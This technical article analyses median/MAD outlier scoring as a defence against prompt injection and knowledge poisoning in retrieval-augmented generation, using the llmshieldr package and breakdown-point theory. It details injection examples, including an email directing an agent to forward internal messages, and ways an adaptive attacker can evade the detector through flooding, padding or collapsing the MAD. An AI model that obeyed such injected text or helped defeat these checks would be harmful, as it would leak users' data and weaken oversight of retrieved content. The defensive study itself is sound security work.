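# How adaptive attackers defeat outlier scoring of retrieved text

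## Retrieved text, prompt injection and the idea of an outlier score

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up documents relevant to a question and gives them to a large language model along with the question. Without retrieval, the model can draw only on its training data, which stops at some date and leaves out private records. If asked for today's share price, it may produce a confident but wrong number. With retrieval, an operator can keep answers current by changing a document instead of retraining the model, and a reader can trace an answer to its source. Operators use RAG with the open web, reference works such as Wikipedia, and private collections such as a hospital's patient notes.

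Retrieval also lets strangers' text into the model's input, and some of that text is hostile. An outlier score is meant to catch hostile text and takes little compute. It flags a document when its length, its density of command words or another measurable feature is far from the values in the documents around it.

### From corpus to answer

Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, describe the process in eight steps, which group naturally into five.

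1. **Corpus.** The operator collects documents $D = \{d_1, \dots, d_n\}$, usually cutting long ones into passages. Software converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and stores the result in a database.
2. **Query.** A user asks a question $q$, and the software computes an embedding for it too.
3. **Top-k retrieval.** A program called the retriever compares the query's embedding with the stored ones and returns the $k$ most similar documents, $D_q = \{d_1, \dots, d_k\}$. The number $k$ is small, often five or ten.
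4. **Prompt.** The software joins the question and the documents into one augmented query, $q' = (q, D_q)$. The operator's standing instructions, the system prompt, usually go on top.
5. **Answer.** The language model, called the generator in this setting, produces the response $y = G(q')$.

The $k$ documents retrieved for one query form a batch. Outlier scoring usually happens after retrieval, before the batch enters the model's prompt.

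*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 papers on attacks and 56 on defences by where each one first acts. Of the attacks, 42 begin by planting content before retrieval. Only four of the defences act at that stage, by checking where documents come from or by tracing a bad answer back to the document behind it. Most defences act later, so most systems have to deal with a planted document after the retriever has picked it.

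### Instructions and false claims

The generator receives the system prompt, the user's question and the $k$ documents as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Markers can show where each part begins, and training can teach a model to give retrieved text less authority, but neither guarantees that the model won't treat a sentence in a document as a command. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing an instruction in content that the model will later process, without typing anything into the system. For example, someone might ask a cooking assistant how long to boil an egg, and one of the retrieved pages might contain a line asking any AI system to reply in rhyme. The injection succeeds if the assistant's answer rhymes.

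Prompt injection can do more harm when the system can also act. The AI developer Anthropic gives an example in the system card (a safety report that accompanies a model's release) for its Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026. An attacker sends an email whose hidden text directs an AI agent to forward a month of internal messages, then waits for the recipient to ask the agent for a summary of the inbox. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without choosing a target.

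In knowledge poisoning, the attacker adds a document that states something false, and the model repeats it. The document doesn't need to contain any instructions, because the model normally relies on the text it retrieves. For example, a planted page might say that a town museum closes on Tuesdays when it closes on Mondays, so a visitor who asks gets the wrong day. The attacker's aim may also be commercial. Arzanipour and colleagues include the case of a planted document that gets a brand mentioned in answers to unrelated questions.

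Their formal definition covers additions only. The attacker's documents $D_{poi}$ join the corpus to make $D' = D \cup D_{poi}$, and the attack on a target query $q^*$ succeeds if at least one of them comes back:

$$R(q^*; D') \cap D_{poi} \neq \emptyset$$

where $R$ is the retriever. This is a low bar, since it counts a success as soon as a planted document enters the batch, whatever the model then answers. A working attack has to win the retrieval and also steer the answer. PoisonedRAG, an attack that Xu and colleagues use as a reference case, does both. With five planted passages per question it reached a 97% success rate on Natural Questions, a standard collection of search queries. The attacker in that experiment knew each question in advance.

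A defender who measures surface features can detect injected instructions more easily than false claims. An injected instruction tends to leave a trace, because instructions contain imperative verbs and address the reader. The museum page leaves no such trace, because a sentence with the wrong weekday has the same length and the same number of command words as a sentence with the right one. A score built on surface features can catch a false claim only through some by-product, such as the extra phrases an attacker adds to make the page rank well.

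Current models resist injection far better than their predecessors did, but how well depends on the attacker, as two Anthropic tests of Fable 5.1 show. The first used a fixed set of attacks that the security company Gray Swan had selected from public competitions. Given 15 attempts, an attacker using this set succeeded 1.0% of the time overall and 0.3% of the time on coding tasks. The second used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its attacks by trial and error. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and succeeded at least once in 31 of them. That number fell to 18 when Anthropic turned on additional detectors that inspect incoming content.

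Part of that gap comes from the larger number of attempts. Anthropic also calls the Shade test deliberately permissive because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models. Real attackers rarely get this kind of practice. Even so, a reader who saw only the results from the fixed collection would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

Results also vary between developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on a similar Gray Swan collection, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies tested agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. Hostile text reaches question-answering systems in a similar way, but these rates may not apply to them.

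### Why compare documents with each other

If some injections will get past the model, a defender would like to remove the documents that carry them. Most ways of recognising such documents require access, computing power or data that the defender may not have. Among the detectors that Xu and colleagues catalogue, RevPRAG inspects the generator's internal activations, which an operator renting a model through an online service cannot see. GMTP masks words in a document and measures the probability that a language model assigns to them, which means running another model over every document. ML-FilterRAG needs data to train its filter.

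A population-relative score measures how far a document's feature lies from those of the documents it is compared with. It requires no labelled attacks, trained classifier or second model. For example, suppose we count the command words per 100 tokens in each of ten encyclopedia passages. Nine passages have between zero and two, and the tenth has nine, so it stands out. A program can detect this by sorting ten numbers a couple of times.

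The comparison also adjusts to the corpus. A fixed limit of three command words per 100 tokens might suit an encyclopedia, but it would flag almost every recipe on a cookery site, because recipes are written as commands. The median in a batch of recipes might be eight, so a page with nine would not stand out. Likewise, a passage that would be unusually long among forum posts is normal among contracts. An operator who serves both kinds of collection can use the same rule for each.

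Such scores usually use the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their median. The more familiar mean and standard deviation work less well here because one extreme document pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation, which partly hides how unusual the document is. The same document hardly moves the median. A common version, the robust z-score, divides a document's distance from the median by a rescaled MAD.

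The documents being scored help set the standard for what counts as normal, so anyone who supplies documents can influence that standard. The score also measures how unusual a document is rather than whether it is hostile, so it can flag an honest page that contains a long table or a list of safety instructions and miss a hostile page that looks ordinary.

Xu and colleagues describe two weaknesses that recur across research on retrieval-time defences. Methods that aggregate over several documents often assume that malicious ones are a bounded minority. Methods that filter documents assume that planted ones look anomalous, have little support from the others, or separate cleanly from them. They argue that fluent attack text that fits its corpus increasingly undermines both assumptions, and they prefer defences based on a document's provenance, its behaviour across many queries or its causal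 influence on the answer. A score computed within a batch is more vulnerable than most of the methods they discuss because it depends on both assumptions.

### What the attacker can do

Whether those assumptions hold depends on the threat model. Here, the attacker can add documents to the corpus, for instance by publishing web pages, contributing to a wiki or sending emails to an indexed inbox. The attacker also knows which features the detection rule uses, how it computes the score, and the threshold above which it flags a document. The attacker cannot change honest documents, the system prompt, the retriever or the generator. An adaptive attacker uses this knowledge of the rule to try to design documents that evade detection.

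Arzanipour and colleagues classify adversaries by their access to the model and their knowledge of its data. Black-box adversaries can only send queries and read the answers, while white-box adversaries can inspect at least some of the model's internals. "Informed" adversaries know part of the training data or the document collection, and "normal" ones know neither. Everything described here requires only black-box access. Some knowledge of the honest documents helps, and it is often easy to get. If the system searches the open web, the attacker can run the likely query, collect the returned pages and compute their median. The classification does not cover knowledge of the detection rule, so that is a separate assumption.

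It is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the threshold, although plenty of real attackers will not. A rule built on document lengths and word counts is easy to guess, and someone who can both add documents and query the system can estimate the threshold by watching which additions change the answer. A defence that depends on secrecy also fails for every operator at once when the secret gets out. Xu and colleagues want developers to test every control against an attacker who knows all of its non-secret details. They found that few defences have been tested against an attacker aware of them, with RobustRAG and RAGShield as the notable exceptions. High detection rates in this literature therefore often come from tests against attackers who made no effort to avoid the defence.

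The contamination fraction ε, the share of *scored* documents that the attacker controls, matters more than the number of documents the attacker can add to the corpus. Five planted passages make up 0.0005% of a corpus of a million, but if all five are among the ten documents scored, ε is 0.5. To achieve this, the attacker has to anticipate the question, or at least its topic, and write passages that the retriever will rank above legitimate ones. PoisonedRAG's results suggest that this is feasible for questions known in advance.

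Three moves are open to such an attacker:

- Flooding means adding documents until they hold a large share of the batch or the corpus, so that the median and the MAD come to describe the attacker's text.
- Padding means adding ordinary text to the payload document (the one that carries the instruction or the false claim), so that its command words make up a smaller share of the whole.
- Matching normal values means writing the payload document so that every feature the rule measures falls inside the honest range.

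### Accurate estimates and visible attacks

Flooding threatens the accuracy of the median and the MAD. In robust statistics, the study of estimates that tolerate bad data, the standard measure of this tolerance is the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can drive an estimate to a useless value. Below that fraction, an attacker can't make the estimate useless whatever numbers they choose, which is why the median looks like a safe basis for a detector.

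Accurate estimates do not guarantee that the detector will catch the attack, whatever their breakdown point. Suppose nine honest pages are between 280 and 340 tokens long and the attacker adds a payload document of 310 tokens. The median and MAD are accurate, but the detector misses the payload document because its length is in the middle of the honest range, which gives it a score close to zero.

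The scoring can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose an attacker controls six of the ten documents in a batch and makes each about 2,000 tokens long. The payload document is much longer than the honest pages, but the median is now also about 2,000 tokens, so the four honest pages look like the outliers.

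## How a median/MAD score is computed and used

llmshieldr, an experimental add-on package for the statistical programming language R, uses the median and the MAD to score retrieved text. Its published examples show how strongly the result depends on the size of the batch and on the choice of feature.

### The median, the MAD and the robust z-score

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the feature values of the $n$ documents in a batch. The median $m$ is the middle value in sorted order, or the average of the two middle values if $n$ is even. In symbols, the MAD is

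$$\mathrm{MAD} = \operatorname{median}\big(|x_1 - m|, \dots, |x_n - m|\big)$$

The robust z-score of document $i$ keeps the sign of the distance, so it is negative for values below the median:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - m}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as the standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD of a large normal sample is about 0.6745 standard deviations. Multiplying by 1.4826, which is 1/0.6745, makes it about one standard deviation. A robust z-score of 2 then means roughly the same as an ordinary z-score of 2, as long as the legitimate values are normally distributed.

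Suppose a batch has seven pages, six of ordinary length and one much longer. The median length is 310 tokens. The pages' distances from the median, in order, are 0, 10, 10, 20, 30, 30 and 890, so the MAD is 20 and the rescaled MAD is 29.65. The mean is 434 and the standard deviation is 338.

| Length in tokens | Distance from median | Robust z-score | Ordinary z-score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 280 | 30 | −1.01 | −0.46 |
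| 290 | 20 | −0.67 | −0.43 |
| 300 | 10 | −0.34 | −0.40 |
| 310 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.37 |
| 320 | 10 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 340 | 30 | 1.01 | −0.28 |
| 1,200 | 890 | 30.0 | 2.26 |

Without the long page, the mean would be 307 and the standard deviation 22. Including the page makes the standard deviation more than fifteen times larger, and the ordinary z-score divides the page's distance from the mean by that larger value. The same page moves the median only from 305 to 310 and the MAD from 15 to 20.

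Making the page longer hardly changes its ordinary z-score. At 12,000 tokens its robust z-score would be 394, but its ordinary z-score would be only 2.27. No value in a sample of $n$ can have an ordinary z-score above $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, which is 2.27 for seven documents. A rule that flags ordinary z-scores above 2.5 therefore can't flag anything in a batch of fewer than nine documents, and a threshold of 3.5 needs at least fifteen. Since retrievers often return five or ten documents, this limit is a practical reason to prefer the median and the MAD.

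### Choosing a threshold

The threshold determines how many honest documents the rule flags by chance. llmshieldr uses 2.5 by default, while *Robust Z-Score* in the machine-learning library Rubix ML uses 3.5. A threshold of 5 suits someone who scores a very large collection and wants almost no false alarms. The table gives the false-alarm rates for a large sample from a normal distribution, counting values that are too high or too low.

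| Threshold | Honest documents flagged | About one in | Per 100,000 documents |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5 | 1.24% | 81 | 1,242 |
| 3.5 | 0.047% | 2,149 | 47 |
| 5 | 0.00006% | 1.7 million | 0.06 |

A service that answers 10,000 questions a day from ten documents each scores 100,000 documents a day. At a threshold of 2.5, it would wrongly flag about 1,240 legitimate documents a day for each feature it measures. At a threshold of 5, it would average less than one false alarm per feature every two weeks. Flagging only high values would halve both rates.

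A higher threshold also lets an attacker use a longer document. If a payload document replaced the long page in the batch of seven, it could have up to 384 tokens without its score passing a threshold of 2.5, up to 413 for a threshold of 3.5, and up to 458 for a threshold of 5.

Thresholds from different programs are comparable only if the programs scale the MAD in the same way. If a program divides by the plain MAD, without the factor of 1.4826, its threshold of 3.5 corresponds to 2.36 on the scale in the table, and the program would flag about 1.8% of honest documents instead of 0.047%.

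### The two scores in llmshieldr

Indraneel Chakraborty published version 0.1.0 of llmshieldr in May 2026 on CRAN, the main archive of R packages. It has few users, with about 1,600 downloads and no packages that depend on it listed on R Observatory's *llmshieldr* page in October 2026. The package makes a good case study because Chakraborty gives the word list, weights and thresholds in llmshieldr's *Policy Design*, where an attacker can read them. The assumption that the attacker knows the rule therefore holds here.

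The package's function for retrieved text, `scan_context()`, takes the documents as rows of a table. According to Chakraborty (2026), in *Safety Guardrails for Large Language Model Workflows*, the function computes two robust z-scores for each row:

- the document's length in characters
- how often the words "ignore", "forget", "override", "instead" and "disregard" occur per 100 tokens

A row receives a finding if either score is "above" the threshold of 2.5. A finding is the package's term for one recorded reason for suspicion. It is unclear from the word "above" whether an unusually short document, with a score below −2.5, also receives one.

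The same function runs text rules that search each document for known injection phrases and similar warning signs. These rules don't compare documents with each other. If the operator supplies a list of trusted sources, the function also adds a finding to any document whose source isn't on the list.

Each finding has a weight based on its severity: 0.1 for low, 0.3 for medium, 0.6 for high and 1.0 for critical. The package adds up a document's weights, caps the total at 1.0 and compares it with two thresholds. Under the default policy, a document that reaches 0.4 is due for redaction, which replaces the suspicious words with a placeholder. The package blocks a document above 0.75 and by default leaves it out of the prompt. A critical finding blocks the document whatever the thresholds are.

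An outlier finding has high severity and an untrusted source has medium severity. Without a limit, a document with an odd length, an odd density of command words and an unknown source would score 1.5 points, and the package would block it. Chakraborty prevents this by capping the combined contribution of these three findings at 0.3 per document, to keep such signals from dominating the result.

### What a flag can change

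With the cap, the outlier scores alone bring a document's score to 0.3, which is below the default threshold for redaction and well below the one for blocking. llmshieldr's *OWASP Coverage* lists the thresholds for the package's other built-in policies. For each policy, the last column below shows how much the text rules must add to a flagged document's score before it is blocked.

| Policy | Redacts from | Blocks above | Needed from text rules |
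|---|---:|---:|---:|
| enterprise_default | 0.40 | 0.75 | more than 0.45 |
| comprehensive | 0.40 | 0.70 | more than 0.40 |
| pharma_gxp | 0.30 | 0.60 | more than 0.30 |
| open_research | 0.80 | 0.95 | more than 0.65 |

The outlier flag can change what happens to a document when the text rules have already found something. Suppose one high-severity finding calls for redaction and gives the document a score of 0.6. The package redacts the matching words and keeps the rest. If the document is also an outlier, its score rises to 0.9 and the package drops it. An attacker whose wording gets past every text rule doesn't face this risk, because there is no text-rule score for the outlier score to add to.

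The decision depends on both the score and the action attached to each finding, which llmshieldr's *Architecture* lists as allow, redact or block. A "block" finding leads to blocking at any score, and a "redact" finding leads to at least redaction. The descriptions of the outlier findings give their severity but not their action, so it could be any of the three.

If the action is "allow", the document passes with a score of 0.3. If it is "redact", the package marks the document for redaction but has nothing to replace. Chakraborty notes that findings of this kind don't rewrite text unless they include character positions, and an outlier score describes a whole document, so it has no natural position to record. The payload would then reach the model unchanged, in a document labeled "redact". The pharma_gxp policy has the same gap, since a score of exactly 0.3 triggers redaction there.

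If the action is "block", the package would drop every outlier, and the cap would serve little purpose. Given Chakraborty's stated reason for the cap, "block" seems unlikely. An operator can check by scanning several harmless documents, one far longer than the rest, and reading the action field of the resulting finding.

The package's dashboard summary can overstate how much findings affect the decision about a document. The summary groups severity weights by risk category. In one published example, one outlier finding and one untrusted source put the category for retrieved documents at 0.9, but together they added at most 0.3 to the score that decided what happened to the document.

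Other developers give outliers more weight. mnemo_core is a memory store for AI agents, and its *poisoning.rs* adds 0.5 points to a record whose embedding lies far from the agent's earlier ones. The developer chose 0.5 because it is enough to mark the record as anomalous. The operator has to switch this check on, and it compares a record with a stored baseline instead of a batch. Unusual length adds only 0.3, so length alone can't mark a record in mnemo_core either.

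Chakraborty gives the outlier score a lower weight, which limits the damage from false alarms. This matters because the score flags many legitimate documents. But the lower weight also means that, under the default policy, a document that is suspicious only as an outlier will most likely reach the model.

### Batches of two and three

With two documents, the median lies halfway between their values, so both values are equally far from it and the MAD equals that distance. The larger value therefore always scores 1/1.4826, or 0.6745, and the smaller one −0.6745, whether the documents are 300 and 310 tokens long or 300 and 300,000. No commonly used threshold will flag either document.

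The introductory page for llmshieldr contains a batch like this, pairing a harmless sentence about password resets with one that tells the model to ignore its instructions and reveal a secret. The package blocks the hostile sentence on four findings. It also reports four findings when it scans that sentence alone as a user's prompt, with no other documents for comparison. The outlier scores don't affect the decision. The manual's example for `scan_context()` also has two rows, so its outlier check can't flag anything either.

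The package's own evaluation does not test the outlier scores. Chakraborty includes a small set of labelled test cases, and llmshieldr's *Getting Started* reports that the package takes the expected action in 86% of them. However, the evaluation function scans each retrieved document as a batch of one, so each document is its own median and its distance from the median is zero. The 86% therefore reflects only the text rules. In llmshieldr's *Evaluation and Evidence*, Chakraborty describes the test set as a starting point and warns against treating its results as proof of security.

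With three documents, flags become possible but unreliable. The median is the middle document's value, and the distances from it are zero, the gap to the value below, and the gap to the value above. The median of those three numbers is the smaller gap. The document across the smaller gap always scores 0.6745 in absolute value, and the one across the larger gap scores

$$|z| = 0.6745 \times \frac{\text{larger gap}}{\text{smaller gap}}$$

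With three documents, a rule with a threshold of 2.5 flags the one farthest from the median if its gap to the median is more than 3.71 times the smaller gap. Three benign pages of 300, 310 and 350 tokens meet this condition. The gaps are 10 and 40 tokens, so the longest page scores 2.70 and is flagged, even though 350 tokens is not an unusual length. It stands out only because the other two pages happen to be almost the same length.

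Such coincidences are common. If three values come from the same normal distribution, the probability that one gap is more than $r$ times the other is

$$P = \frac{6}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sqrt{3}}{2r+1}\right)$$

For a threshold of 2.5, $r$ is 3.71 and $P$ is 39%, so the rule flags an honest document in about two out of five batches of three. That is 13% of all documents, compared with 1.24% in a large sample. Raising the threshold doesn't help much. At 3.5 the rule still flags a document in 29% of batches, and at 5 in 21%.

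The problem eases as the batch grows, because the MAD depends less on a single pair of neighbours. In a batch of five, the MAD is the distance from the median document to its second-nearest neighbour. Even at ten, it is a rough estimate, so false-alarm rates in ordinary retrieval are higher than those for large samples. A system may also retrieve ten documents but score fewer after removing duplicates or irrelevant results. An operator could set a minimum batch size and skip the comparison for smaller batches.

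### When the MAD is zero

The MAD is zero whenever more than half of the documents have the same value. This happens routinely with counts of rare words. Most encyclopedia passages contain none of llmshieldr's five command words, so eight passages in a batch of ten might have a density of zero. The median and the MAD are then both zero, and the robust z-score formula divides by zero.

The programmer has to decide what happens next, and this decision can determine whether the rule flags anything. The table shows four options for a threshold of 2.5, assuming that all documents with command words have the same density of them.

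| When the MAD is zero, the code ... | One of three documents has a command word | One of ten | Two of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| sets all scores to zero | no flag | no flag | no flag |
| divides by zero or a tiny constant | flag | flag | both flagged |
| uses the mean and standard deviation | 1.15, no flag | 2.85, flag | 1.90, no flag |
| uses 1.2533 times the mean distance from the median | 2.39, no flag | 7.98, flag | 3.99, both flagged |

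anomalyx, a detector for unusual entries in tables, uses the mean and standard deviation in this situation. The fallback brings back the weakness that the MAD was supposed to remove. One document with command words in a batch of ten passes the threshold, but if a second document has the same density, neither does. The amount of suspicious language makes no difference either. One command word per 100 tokens gives the same score as twenty, because the standard deviation grows in proportion.

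The manual's description of `scan_context()` gives no rule for a MAD of zero, but an example in llmshieldr's *RAG Pipeline* narrows the possibilities. It places the same hostile sentence as before in a batch with two harmless ones. Only the hostile sentence contains a command word, so two of the three densities are zero and the MAD is zero. The package now reports six findings instead of four. One new finding is for an untrusted source, because this example uses a list of trusted sources, and the other is for an unusual density of command words.

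Three of the four options in the table would not have produced that finding, so the package must divide by zero, by a tiny constant or by some fixed minimum spread. Plain division by zero would be enough to produce it, because R treats a positive number divided by zero as infinity, which is above any threshold. The exact rule is in `R/scan_context.R`, where the package keeps its outlier checks.

The two examples show how unstable the score is. The same hostile sentence scores 0.6745 and is not flagged when it appears with one harmless sentence, but scores high enough for a high-severity finding when it appears with two. The flag made no difference to the outcome in the three-document example, because a text rule had already produced a critical finding and blocked the sentence.

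This fallback can flag harmless documents. "Instead" is an ordinary English word, found in recipes ("use oil instead of butter") and manuals ("use the side door instead of the main entrance"). If most of the batch contains none of the five words and the code divides by zero, one such sentence is enough for a flag. In a batch of ten where six pages contain none of the words, four harmless pages that each use "instead" once would all receive a high-severity finding.

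A fixed minimum for the spread would flag fewer documents. Suppose the code never lets the rescaled MAD fall below one command word per 100 tokens. When the median and the MAD are both zero, a document then needs more than 2.5 command words per 100 tokens to be flagged. This is a sensible rule, but the limit is the same for every batch in which most documents have no command words, so the score no longer adjusts to the corpus in those cases.

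Length scores can have the same problem when the stored passages have a fixed size. If the size is 1,000 characters, most passages in a batch may have exactly that length, and the MAD is again zero. The last passage of each document is usually shorter because it holds the leftover text. A rule that flags both unusually short and unusually long passages could flag these legitimate ones, while an attacker could avoid being flagged by writing exactly 1,000 characters.

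Honest documents alone cause a zero MAD in all these cases. An attacker can also force the MAD towards zero, which is known as implosion in robust statistics.

### Skewed lengths

When passages have no fixed size, their lengths tend to be skewed, with many short passages and a few much longer ones. The robust z-score uses the same MAD above and below the median, so it suits values that spread evenly around the median. With skewed values, it is too strict on one side and too lenient on the other.

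For example, nine legitimate pages with lengths of 150, 180, 200, 220, 250, 320, 450, 600 and 800 tokens have a median of 250 and a MAD of 70, or 103.8 after rescaling. The two longest pages score 3.37 and 5.30, so a rule with a threshold of 2.5 flags both. The rule can't flag a page for being too short, because even an empty document would score only −2.41 against these nine.

A common fix is to score the logarithm of the length, which compares ratios instead of differences. A page twice the median length is then as far from the median as a page half the median length. In this batch, the longest page's score falls from 5.30 to 2.39, and the rule flags none of the honest pages. The rule can also detect very short documents. Measured against the same nine pages, a 50-token page now scores −3.30, compared with −1.93 before.

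Another repair is to compute two MADs, one from the values at or below the median and one from the values at or above it. Here the lower MAD is 50 and the upper MAD is 200. Dividing each page's distance from the median by the MAD for its side gives the longest page a score of 1.85 and the shortest a score of −1.35. A page of 50 tokens would score −2.70. But each MAD now uses only five of the nine documents, so it is less stable, and an attacker needs fewer documents to shift it.

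Neither repair solves the problem with command words. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and the usual workaround of adding one first leaves all the zeros equal, so the MAD is still zero. Splitting the MAD may not help either, because if eight out of ten densities are zero, most of the values at or above the median are also zero.

Both repairs also let an attacker use longer documents. With the nine pages and a threshold of 2.5, the plain score flags any document longer than 509 tokens. Taking logarithms raises that limit to about 845 tokens, and using separate MADs raises it to 991. An operator who wants to keep the legitimate 800-token page therefore has to accept a payload document of the same length.

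## What the breakdown point guarantees and what it does not

Small batches, tied values and skewed lengths distort the median and the MAD, and an attacker can also distort them deliberately. According to robust statistics, an attacker must control half of the documents in the batch to move the median without limit, but the MAD can fail with fewer. Even with too few documents to break down either estimate, an attacker can considerably increase the length a page can reach without being flagged.

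### The definition

The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in 1968, and David Donoho and Peter Huber published a simpler version for finite samples in 1983. Take a batch of $n$ honest values, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and let an attacker replace $j$ of them with any numbers at all. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, define the breakdown point of an estimate $T$ as

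$$\varepsilon^*(T, x) = \frac{1}{n}\min\Big\{\, j : \sup_{x'} |T(x) - T(x')| = \infty \Big\}$$

where $x'$ is any batch that shares at least $n - j$ values with $x$. An estimate thus counts as useless once the attacker can move it as far as they like. The mean has a breakdown point of $1/n$, because one document is enough.

Counting replacements suits retrieval because the retriever returns a fixed number of documents, so each attacker document in the batch takes the place of an honest one.

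The infinity in the definition is an idealisation. A page has a finite number of tokens and at most 100 command words per 100 tokens, so the median of such a feature can never go to infinity. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) defends the idealisation by comparing it to a derivative, which is also defined by a limit but describes what a function does over small, finite steps. The definition would be less simple if it used some large number instead of infinity. For a bounded feature, the breakdown point is best read as the number of documents at which the attacker, rather than the honest pages, determines where the estimate lies.

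### Why the median holds until half the batch is hostile

In a batch of five documents, the median length is the third value in sorted order. If it were above every honest value, the third, fourth and fifth values would all have to be the attacker's. An attacker with two documents therefore can't push the median above the honest range or, by the same argument, below it. An attacker with three documents can make all three a million tokens long, which makes the median a million.

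In a batch of ten, the median is the average of the fifth and sixth smallest values. To push either one outside the range of the honest values, an attacker must control the five highest or the five lowest values in the batch. An attacker with four documents cannot do this, so the median stays within the honest range. An attacker with five documents can place them all above the honest values. The sixth value is then the attacker's, and raising it raises the median without limit.

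The same reasoning works for any batch size $n$ and gives a breakdown point of $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$, where the brackets mean rounding down.

An honest majority keeps the median within the range of honest values, but not necessarily near the middle of it. If an attacker supplies four of nine documents and makes them far longer than the other five, the median length is that of the longest honest document, even though the median has not formally broken down.

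### Explosion and implosion of the MAD

The MAD can implode to zero, but it can also grow without limit, which statisticians call explosion. Rousseeuw's course slides *Robust Statistics* (2019) define the breakdown point of a scale estimate by whichever of the two takes less contamination to cause. Because a robust z-score divides by the MAD, explosion makes all scores small, so the rule flags nothing, while implosion gives an enormous score to any document that differs even slightly from the median.

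Explosion, which means making the MAD arbitrarily large, takes as many documents as moving the median arbitrarily far. If the attacker controls two of five documents, three honest values remain and the median lies within their range. The distance from each honest value to the median is then at most the width of that range, and so is the MAD, which is the third-smallest of the five distances. If the attacker controls three documents, they can set the lengths to, say, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens. The median is then 10,000 and the MAD is close to 10,000.

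Implosion can take fewer documents, and the attacker needs no unusual values to cause it. Suppose a batch of five contains three honest pages of 290, 310 and 340 tokens and two attacker documents of exactly 310. The distances from the median are 0, 0, 0, 20 and 30, so the MAD is zero. Two documents are enough to break the scale estimate here, even though the median would withstand them.

If the MAD is zero and the program divides by a tiny constant instead, it flags the pages of 290 and 340 tokens and keeps one honest page and both of the attacker's pages.

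Gather and Hilker (1997), in *A Note on Tyler's Modification of the MAD for the Stahel–Donoho Estimator*, prove the counts for explosion and implosion separately. The counts below apply when no two honest values are equal.

| Documents in the batch | To move the median without limit | To explode the MAD | To make the MAD zero |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
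| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Batches with an even number of documents are only slightly safer in practice. An attacker who is one document short of making the MAD zero can still make it very small. Gather and Hilker's lower bound on the MAD is half the smallest gap between two different honest values, and in a batch of honest pages that gap may be only a token or two.

Implosion is even easier when honest documents share a value. If $c$ of them do, the attacker needs only $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor - c + 1$ copies of that value. Davies and Gather's 2007 paper gives an example with eleven numbers, five of which are 1.3. Replacing the smallest number, 1.0, with another 1.3 makes six of the eleven equal, and the MAD drops from 0.2 to zero. The MAD's breakdown point at this sample is therefore 1/11, the same as the mean's.

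They also describe a modified MAD that repairs this. The ordinary MAD is the distance around the median that covers half of the values. The modified version covers half of the values plus half of the largest group of equal values. In the example, it rises from 0.3 to 0.4 after the replacement instead of falling to zero, and the attacker needs three replacements to break it.

*Alternatives to the median absolute deviation* (Rousseeuw and Croux, 1993) proposes another well-known substitute, $Q_n$, which doesn't need a median. It takes roughly the lower quarter point of the distances between all pairs of values. $Q_n$ is more precise than the MAD. For large normal samples, Rousseeuw gives an efficiency of 82% for $Q_n$ and 37% for the MAD. To reach the same precision, $Q_n$ therefore needs about 1.2 documents, and the MAD about 2.7, for every one that the standard deviation needs. Using $Q_n$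 would reduce false alarms among honest documents, but it would not protect against copying. In a batch of five, $Q_n$ is a multiple of the third-smallest of the ten pairwise distances. If two of the five values are copies of an honest one, three of those distances are zero, and so is $Q_n$.

### Why no adaptive rule can pass one half

No shift-equivariant estimate of the centre can survive six hostile documents out of ten. An estimate is shift-equivariant if adding the same number to every value adds that number to the estimate. The mean and the median both have this property, and a population-relative score relies on it to adjust to the corpus.

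Suppose an attacker wrote three of six pages, and the pages have lengths of 280, 300, 330, 2,280, 2,300 and 2,330 tokens. The attacker's pages could be the three long ones or the three short ones. The lengths are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the lengths must give the same estimate. An estimate near 300 is wrong by about 2,000 tokens if the long pages are honest, and an estimate near 2,300 is wrong by about as much if the short pages are. An estimate halfway between is wrong by about 1,000 tokens in both cases. The attacker can also make the gap much larger than 2,000 tokens, which makes these errors larger.

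The general proof has the same structure. Take an honest batch $x$ with an even number of documents, and let $x + \lambda$ be the batch with $\lambda$ added to every value. Build a mixed batch $y$ from the first half of $x$ and the second half of $x + \lambda$. An attacker can turn either batch into $y$ by replacing half of its documents. Shift-equivariance gives $T(x + \lambda) = T(x) + \lambda$, so

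$$|T(y) - T(x)| + |T(y) - T(x + \lambda)| \ge \lambda$$

At least one of the two errors is $\lambda/2$ or more. If it is the second, subtracting $\lambda$ from everything turns it into an equally large error at $x$. The attacker can choose $\lambda$ as large as they like, so the error at $x$ has no bound and the estimate breaks down.

The argument depends on an exact symmetry between the two groups. In their 2005 paper, Davies and Gather change one of six values by 0.01, which destroys the symmetry. The median still breaks down, but one can now construct shift-equivariant estimates that don't. They concede that such estimates may look artificial, and conclude that the link between equivariance and the one-half limit is more fragile than statisticians usually think. This helps a defender little, because an attacker who can read the honest pages can copy the spacing of their lengths exactly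 and restore the symmetry.

Outside knowledge can lift the limit. Davies and Gather note that a breakdown point of 1 is possible if the analyst knows the range in which the true centre must lie. An operator who knows that typical pages have between 200 and 500 tokens can confine the estimate to that range, and it will stay there however many documents an attacker adds. But the rule then no longer adapts to a new corpus by itself, and someone has to supply and maintain the range.

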